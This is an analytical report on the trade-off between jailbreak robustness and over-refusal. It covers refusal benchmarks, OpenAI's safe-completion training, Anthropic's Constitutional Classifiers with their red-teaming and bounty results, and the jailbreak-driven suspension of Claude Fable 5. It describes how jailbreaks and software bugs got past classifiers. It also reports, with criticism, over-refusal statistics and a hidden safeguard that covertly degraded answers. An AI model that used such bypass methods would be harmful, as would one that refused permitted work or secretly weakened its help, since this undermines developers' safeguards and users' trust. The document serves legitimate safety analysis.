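Most of the harmful prompts in that study were offensive or dangerous requests without an elaborate jailbreak. Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model from the same family as the Qwen model in that study, had a risk score of 56.43 on FORTRESS, among the worst in the table. The two models differ in size, but Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within a family. Qwen's developers seem to have taught the models to refuse plain harmful requests without making them resistant to disguised ones.

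*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports almost the opposite result, a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Its harmless questions are close to the boundary of what a model should answer. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of those questions. If a test's harmless prompts hardly resemble its harmful ones, a developer can reduce either harmful answers or needless refusals without increasing the other, so the trade-off may not show up.

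Comparing models from many developers can also hide a trade-off that each developer faces. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gave 72 models harmful commands for a simulated hospital robot, along with harmless rewrites of the same commands. Over-refusal and violations hardly correlated overall (−0.099), but the correlation was −0.893 within the Claude family and −0.821 within Gemini. Plausibly, developers differ in skill, which weakens the overall correlation, while each one faces something like its own trade-off curve between over-refusal and violations. However, these were plain commands rather than jailbreaks, and the correlation is weaker among the seven Claude models in FORTRESS, at about −0.43.

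*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) extended the FORTRESS method to Korean and to newer models. In English, closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused 61.2% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of harmless ones, while open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 refused 23.2% and 4.6%. Refusing more helped the closed models a lot, since they refused 38 points more of the adversarial prompts and only 2.4 points more of the harmless ones. Translating the prompts into Korean raised the closed models' refusal rates by 4.7 points on adversarial prompts and 4.3 points on harmless ones. These additional refusals helped much less because they fell about equally on both kinds of prompt.

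Some of the failures had little to do with a model's threshold for refusing. Lee and colleagues looked at cases where the same model refused one version of a prompt and complied with another. In roughly a third of the cases where they could read the model's reasoning, the reasoning identified the trick and the model complied anyway. Refusing more borderline requests seems unlikely to fix such failures.

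### Changing the defence and keeping the model

Experiments that add defences to the same base model avoid the problem of comparing different models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives FORTRESS results for Palmyra x6, a model for tool use, with and without a system message, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The message lowered the risk score from 41.6 to 33.0, and the model still answered 96.4% of harmless prompts with it, so over-refusal rose by at most 3.6 points. The message also takes almost no effort to add. These are the vendor's own figures, from a different judge than the leaderboard's.

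Other defences have less predictable effects. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that two prompt-based defences caused very different amounts of over-refusal depending on the model. A third, which has the model paraphrase the request, caused the fewest refusals but reduced protection somewhat. *TERM* (2026) reports a defence that beat seven others on both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal in all three base models tested. The researchers were testing their own method, but if the result holds up, models with the other seven defences could also have improved on both.

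### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

All of these scores measure how often a model refuses. *OR-Bench* had already called refusal a "false binary", since a model can often give a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers.

OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues gave it two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the neutral-sounding request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although a full answer to either would have been equally dangerous.

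Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that full instructions for something dangerous have h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

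Unlike the InstructGPT formula, which added its terms, this reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation. Helpfulness can still make up for a mild violation. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 earns 0.72, more than the fully safe overview. This reward therefore reduces the conflict between helpfulness and safety but doesn't remove it in borderline cases.

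OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about wrongdoing, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were less serious. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests, and more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The gain on malicious requests is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

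Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

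The differences between o3 and GPT-5 were larger. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was a more capable model with different training data, so the matched pair is better evidence about the method.

The two models in that pair had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, so their results are some of the clearest evidence that a developer can reduce harmful answers and unhelpful ones together. The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because OpenAI sampled prompts from its users and did not measure how long an expert would need to break either version.

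Later tests suggest that models have learned the behaviour only partly. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models on images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions 7.9% of the time on average, the best result of any family. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave models the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious wording. Some models changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase, and some gave general answers that were still unsafe. A developer could make such a model refuse more often without making it more consistent.

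## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–2026

Anthropic has estimated how much effort it takes to jailbreak several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers defence. It has also published how often each version refused requests and how much computing power it used. We can therefore examine whether the company had to give up helpfulness each time it made jailbreaks harder.

### From a written constitution to a working classifier

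The classifiers are based on a constitution, a written list of blocked and allowed content. In the chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published, the blocked side covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly restricted chemicals, and evading the controls on buying them. The much longer allowed side includes harmless chemistry, such as how baking works, and harmless requests on other subjects. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because Anthropic wanted other safeguards to handle those. Training on both sides instead of only the blocked side improved robustness by more than 40% at the same limits on false positives.

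The model that writes the training examples has had no refusal training, but it still refuses sometimes. Refusals would make the training data worse, so a second model filters them out. If a new jailbreak appears or a new topic becomes dangerous, the researchers can edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain without collecting real examples by hand.

The input classifier is a language model that reads a description of its task and then the request, and predicts the words of a verdict. The output classifier has an extra layer that produces a score at every token. In tests, the first design was slightly more accurate even on answers, but Sharma and colleagues chose the second for the output classifier because it made stopping an answer midway simpler to implement.

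Training the output classifier is awkward because each label describes a whole answer, while the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are its scores at successive tokens, the score that counts in training at token t is

(1 − ω) × pₜ + ω × (the highest score so far)

where ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first every token's own score counts, which keeps the training stable. Later the highest score takes over, which matches real use, since one high score ends the answer for good. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the answer too late, after it had already given harmful information, in only 117 cases.

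### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants through the bug-bounty company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and told them how the system was built. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the red-teamers spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's headline figure is "over 3,000". They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on participants' self-reported hours.

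Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the red-teamers' 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the best red-teamer reached six by combining all of their reports.

These counts could be too high or too low. The automated grader gave points for matching details, so a very long answer could score well without being much use. But red-teamers had little reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail, because that was enough to earn the money.

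One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a bug in the software around the classifier. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the bug let the system send up to 128 more tokens afterward.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, and refusal training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it to 0.5%. So nearly all the protection against these prompts came from the classifiers. The 16% is low because red-teamers had often changed a question so much to get it past the safeguards that even an unguarded model didn't give a harmful answer.

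The prototype's 44% refusal rate made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then used better methods to train new classifiers on the same weapons topics. The refusal rate fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the old prompts succeeded. Most of the prototype's refusals had therefore added no protection against those prompts. It is harder to say whether the extra refusals would have helped against new prompts, because the red-teamers never attacked the improved version.

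### A usable version for chemical weapons

The best-known figures come from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reported that they succeeded 86% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, and 4.4% with the classifiers added. The 86% is not typical of jailbreaks, because the researchers had thrown out every prompt that failed on a model without safeguards.

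This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase is not comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the prototype covered more kinds of weapon. The 1.74% is a better comparison for the prototype.

Users who asked about chemistry were refused more often than the average suggests. In a sample of ordinary chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally wrongly blocked fewer questions. A developer can therefore refuse fewer harmless chemistry questions without weakening the defence, if it pays to run a larger classifier.

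The input classifier accounted for roughly 97% of the 23.7% overhead, because it was the same size as the output classifier but read far more text. In Anthropic's traffic sample, the average request, including the earlier conversation, was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average answer was about 600. Anthropic later removed most of this overhead by no longer running a full-sized classifier on every request.

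### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. It counted 339 participants who answered at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

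No entrant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The prototype had survived a similar number of hours without a universal jailbreak. If the challenge system was close to the usable version, the two results fit the trade-off explanation quite well, because only the system that refused nearly half of all traffic held out. But Anthropic's account gives no refusal rate for the challenge system, and the questions and participants were different. One universal jailbreak is also too few to conclude with any confidence that the two systems differed in robustness.

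Real attackers would have faced some difficulties that participants didn't. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon can only find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrained them after learning of a jailbreak.

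### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing found attacks that got past the paired input and output classifiers, but these attacks often made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers were still worried by the gap between the two results, since it suggests that someone could find an attack that impairs the model less.

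Anthropic first replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the request. This needed no new training method, because Anthropic kept the existing input classifier running while the model wrote. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair because a larger model was now checking the answers.

To reduce compute, Anthropic put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the exchange classifier. The small classifier read everything and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A good part of the saving came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which had already cut compute about threefold.

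The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model already computes ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

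A simple probe makes too many mistakes, so Anthropic changed the training in two ways. It averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't make a whole answer look harmful. It also gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give weapons advice. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. With the new weighting, the probe can score that paragraph as harmless and raise its score when the answer turns dangerous.

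On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to miss different things, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

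The stored exchanges are a weaker test than live red-teaming because nobody had written them to fool a probe. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result. This probably doesn't matter much, since equal weights did nearly as well.

### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared all these designs with their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

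| System | Production traffic refused | Classifier compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 5 |
| Final system (probe, then probe and classifier) | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 1 |

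The compute column shows how much compute the classifiers use relative to each other and excludes the compute used by the model they guard. The paper's 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold.

The "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's post is the cost of the final system as a share of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% from 2025 was a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model. The same classifier cost is a smaller share of a more expensive model's cost, so some of the fall from 23.7% to 1% may come from the change of model.

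In its post, Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the final system's refusal rate, comparing its 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The final system refused slightly more queries than the two intermediate designs, with about 1,400 more refusals per 10 million queries than the cascade. Anthropic seems to have accepted this in return for an eightfold cut in compute, but the systems guarded different models and handled different traffic, which could explain such a small difference.

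### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The maximum reward had risen to $35,000 by then, and Anthropic gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria.

One vulnerability is too few to establish that the final system is the strongest of the four. If it were as weak as the previous generation, red-teamers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. This estimate crudely treats every query as an independent try. There is stronger evidence that the three newer designs, taken together, improve on the previous generation, with eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000. Even that comparison is imperfect,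 because Anthropic replaced half of the questions partway through.

The estimated effort for an attack depends on whose hours we count. The person who found the one vulnerability needed 30 hours, while all the red-teamers together spent 1,736. Someone who already knows they are very good at this might plan on about 30 hours. A typical attacker should expect to need much longer, or to fail.

A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't show that none exists. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account. They found one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

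Anthropic both built and tested these systems. It chose the questions, wrote the grading criteria and decided what counted as high-risk, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The second paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't repeat the red-teaming. Both papers report many unflattering results, including the 44% refusal rate and the universal jailbreaks from outside the bounty. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have also tested versions of the system.

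### How much of the weakness was under-investment?

The cost of running these safeguards fell about 29-fold in roughly a year, mostly through existing methods. Researchers had been training linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016, and had been combining classifiers for even longer. The exchange classifier was the old input classifier given more text to process. This suggests that Anthropic could have had a stronger defence in early 2025 if it had worked on the problem sooner or been willing to spend more on computing power.

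Under-investment is only part of the explanation, though, because technical advances also improved the achievable trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. The probe performed noticeably worse without the new training methods, and the final system depends on Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't exist when Anthropic ran its public challenge.

Under-investment is a more plausible explanation for remaining jailbreaks at developers that relied on refusal training alone. In Anthropic's synthetic test, adding classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% while barely increasing refusals. A developer that knew of this result and still didn't use classifiers for the most dangerous topics was passing up a large improvement with fairly small drawbacks.

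Anthropic doesn't use its classifiers for every model or customer. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifiers among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry, the protections it lists are refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic also lets some customers use its models without the classifiers, after checking that they are legitimate organisations with good information security. These are choices about where protection is worth the trouble, and exempting vetted customers is a sensible way to spare scientists from wrongful refusals.

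Some of the gaps look more like oversights. The classifiers didn't run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models that way and wouldn't have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. A developer can fix problems like these without refusing more requests.

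### The case that the problem is hard

Under-investment is a less convincing explanation for the vulnerabilities red-teamers found in the later systems. By January 2026 Anthropic had worked on this defence for more than a year and paid for thousands of hours of attacks on it. It also had a commercial reason to succeed, because its policy required working safeguards before it could release more capable models. Skilled people could still find a high-risk vulnerability in about 30 hours. If Anthropic could have removed the last few vulnerabilities easily, it presumably would have.

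Anthropic believes that once it knows about a jailbreak, it can quickly patch it by generating similar jailbreaks and training a new classifier on them. This helps most when attackers publish their methods or set off the monitoring. It does little against a careful attacker who uses a jailbreak before anyone notices. Defending against such an attacker depends on making the next jailbreak hard to find, and the measured times to find one haven't risen steadily. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average, less than in the exchange classifier before it.

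How serious this is depends on how much robustness a weapons safeguard needs. Thirty hours of expert work would deter nearly everyone who is merely curious, but a group seriously trying to build a chemical weapon could manage it. That group would still have to avoid being banned, and might end up with a model that gets half its science wrong. The results therefore don't prove that Anthropic has reached the limit of what it can defend against, but they make it hard to believe that the remaining jailbreaks exist only because nobody tried to prevent them.

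Anthropic also got these results on an unusually favourable subject. The classifiers in both papers cover a few types of weapons, and for chemical weapons Anthropic could start from an official list of restricted substances. Even there, the 2025 version wrongly blocked about a quarter of the hardest chemistry questions. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also used classifiers for cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

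## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, because of a jailbreak. This gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to fix it. Anthropic's efforts to prevent jailbreaks before and after the withdrawal, and the effect of those efforts on ordinary users, help show how far the remaining jailbreaks are a matter of choice.

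### From release to return

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. In April Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

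Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and issued an export control order late in the afternoon on Friday 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

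On 26 June, the government let some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What the safeguards had to hold back

Without its safeguards, the model is very good at breaking into software. In one test, Anthropic gave it crashes that an older model had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the company's most capable public model until then. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so real attacks would be harder, but the gap gives a rough idea of what Fable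 5's safeguards had to keep from the public.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5's hacking ability and judged that it could attack a small company's weakly secured network if it was already inside. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

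The company also had money at stake. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours on red-teaming. An external bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours and produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

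The cybersecurity classifiers followed the design of Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges altered to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, then added attacks from automated red-teamers. In ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, taking 27 turns on average to flag one. The result shows that they cover the subject well, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against a jailbreak, because the attempts were undisguised.

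### A deliberately oversized margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits some, such as writing ransomware. High-risk dual-use requests include developing exploits and testing a network by attacking it, which security professionals do every day. Low-risk dual-use requests include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Debugging and installing security updates count as benign.

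Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones because Anthropic chose to include a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic knew the false positives would frustrate users, but says it "made this tradeoff in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available".

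A margin can stop a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier gives a ransomware request a score of 0.9 and a harmless debugging request a score of 0.4, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the ransomware request's score to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would let both requests through, while a threshold of 0.3 would block both. The lower threshold works even if Anthropic has never seen the disguise, so a margin offers some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. A disguise that lowers the score to 0.2 would still succeed.

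The margin also let Anthropic launch sooner. According to the system card, the company "prioritized robustness and coverage of our classifiers in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Harmless requests were therefore flagged partly for protection and partly to allow an earlier release. If Anthropic had waited, it might have offered the same protection with fewer false positives.

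### How much users lost

Help Net Security reported that, at launch, the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is up to a hundred times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final weapons classifier had flagged in earlier tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests, Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects, and some of the requests they stopped were harmful.

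The safeguards affected biology users most, because Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all of their queries. The day after launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to Opus 4.8. Within days, it stopped rerouting that question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the release but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic later cited users' complaints as a sign that the safeguards were strong.

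The fallback to Opus 4.8 made these blocks less annoying, but developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's main programming interface had to set it up themselves. Otherwise, the system refused the request.

Business customers also had to accept 30-day data retention, even when they used Fable 5 through other companies' platforms, according to the trade publication VKTR. Anthropic said it would not train Claude on the data. In its June statement, Anthropic called retention "a policy change that carries real costs for us with customers" and said it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic probably would not have annoyed paying customers with this policy if it didn't care about jailbreaks.

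### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which Anthropic had described on page 13 of a 319-page system card. If a classifier detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, the system would weaken Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful models without comparable safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

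Many AI researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user.

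"We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers. Making a safeguard visible could plausibly increase false positives. An attacker who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may not realise there is anything to get around. A visible classifier may therefore need to block more borderline requests to give the same protection.

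Secrecy would also have harmed innocent users, because a researcher whose work the classifier misread would have received worse help without knowing it and couldn't have complained. Without such complaints, Anthropic would have found it harder to notice its mistakes. Here the company had traded users' trust for robustness, and it changed its mind once it saw how much trust it was losing.

### Did the bypass expose anything dangerous?

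Anthropic's main argument was that other models could do the same things. It reviewed the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. It concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

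The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but it covers only the flaws in that report. Mythos 5 can exploit flaws that other models can't, and a test on easy flaws can't show whether the technique would also have given attackers access to that ability.

Anthropic also described the unlocked behaviour as routine defensive work. That description fits the vulnerability-finding better than the exploit code. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of categories that put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. The classifiers therefore seem to have missed something close to what Anthropic most wanted them to catch, though Anthropic may well be right that the danger was small, since a demonstration for a known flaw is far from a finished weapon.

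Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* sided with Anthropic, calling the bypass minor at most and the government's response outsized, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics. It also said the technique took almost no effort, which would count against the safeguards. The security expert Schneier (2026) was more critical, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5's guardrails were meant to prevent cyberattacks and that the restriction had failed within days.

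The government's reasons are hard to assess because its letter gave no details, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Officials may have worried more about the model behind the safeguards than about the few flaws it had found. Techzine repeats a claim that the National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours.

The return of Fable 5 depended on more than a better classifier, and politics may have played a part. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic might simply need an "attitude fix". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases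 and report malicious activity.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That assessment would be compatible with the national ban that the old safeguards had just led to, because safeguards can be the strongest available and still not be strong enough for a particular model.

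Anthropic argued that nobody could meet the standard the order implied. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns. Those partners could still use the model, so the government wasn't demanding perfect safeguards before any release.

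### The price of the repair

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and had it ready in less than three weeks. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find another. A 1% failure rate would also do little to stop someone who could keep trying. If every attempt were independent, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the attempts would resemble each other, and an account with so many blocked requests should attract attention.

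The repair made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Coding and debugging are among the model's most common uses, so even a small increase could affect many users.

Anthropic accepted these extra false positives to block something that, by its own assessment, posed little danger. That choice makes more sense as a way to get the model back on sale than as a way to prevent harm.

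Anthropic later relaxed its policy on finding vulnerabilities. Any user can look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained through a bypass in June was therefore available on request by September, and no longer counted as a jailbreak because Anthropic had changed its rules.

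The company kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. It still reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more blocks than for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which sends some biology requests to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the change reduced these fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

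Anthropic retrained the classifier on a constitution that described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Users could now expect help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. The system still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

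Anthropic's reason for caution with those subjects was that people with harmful aims can pass off dangerous work as legitimate research. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figures for robustness, such as how many jailbreaks the old and new versions stopped or how long red-teamers spent on either. "Generally triggers" could describe performance on plain requests, which is a much easier test than a determined attack.

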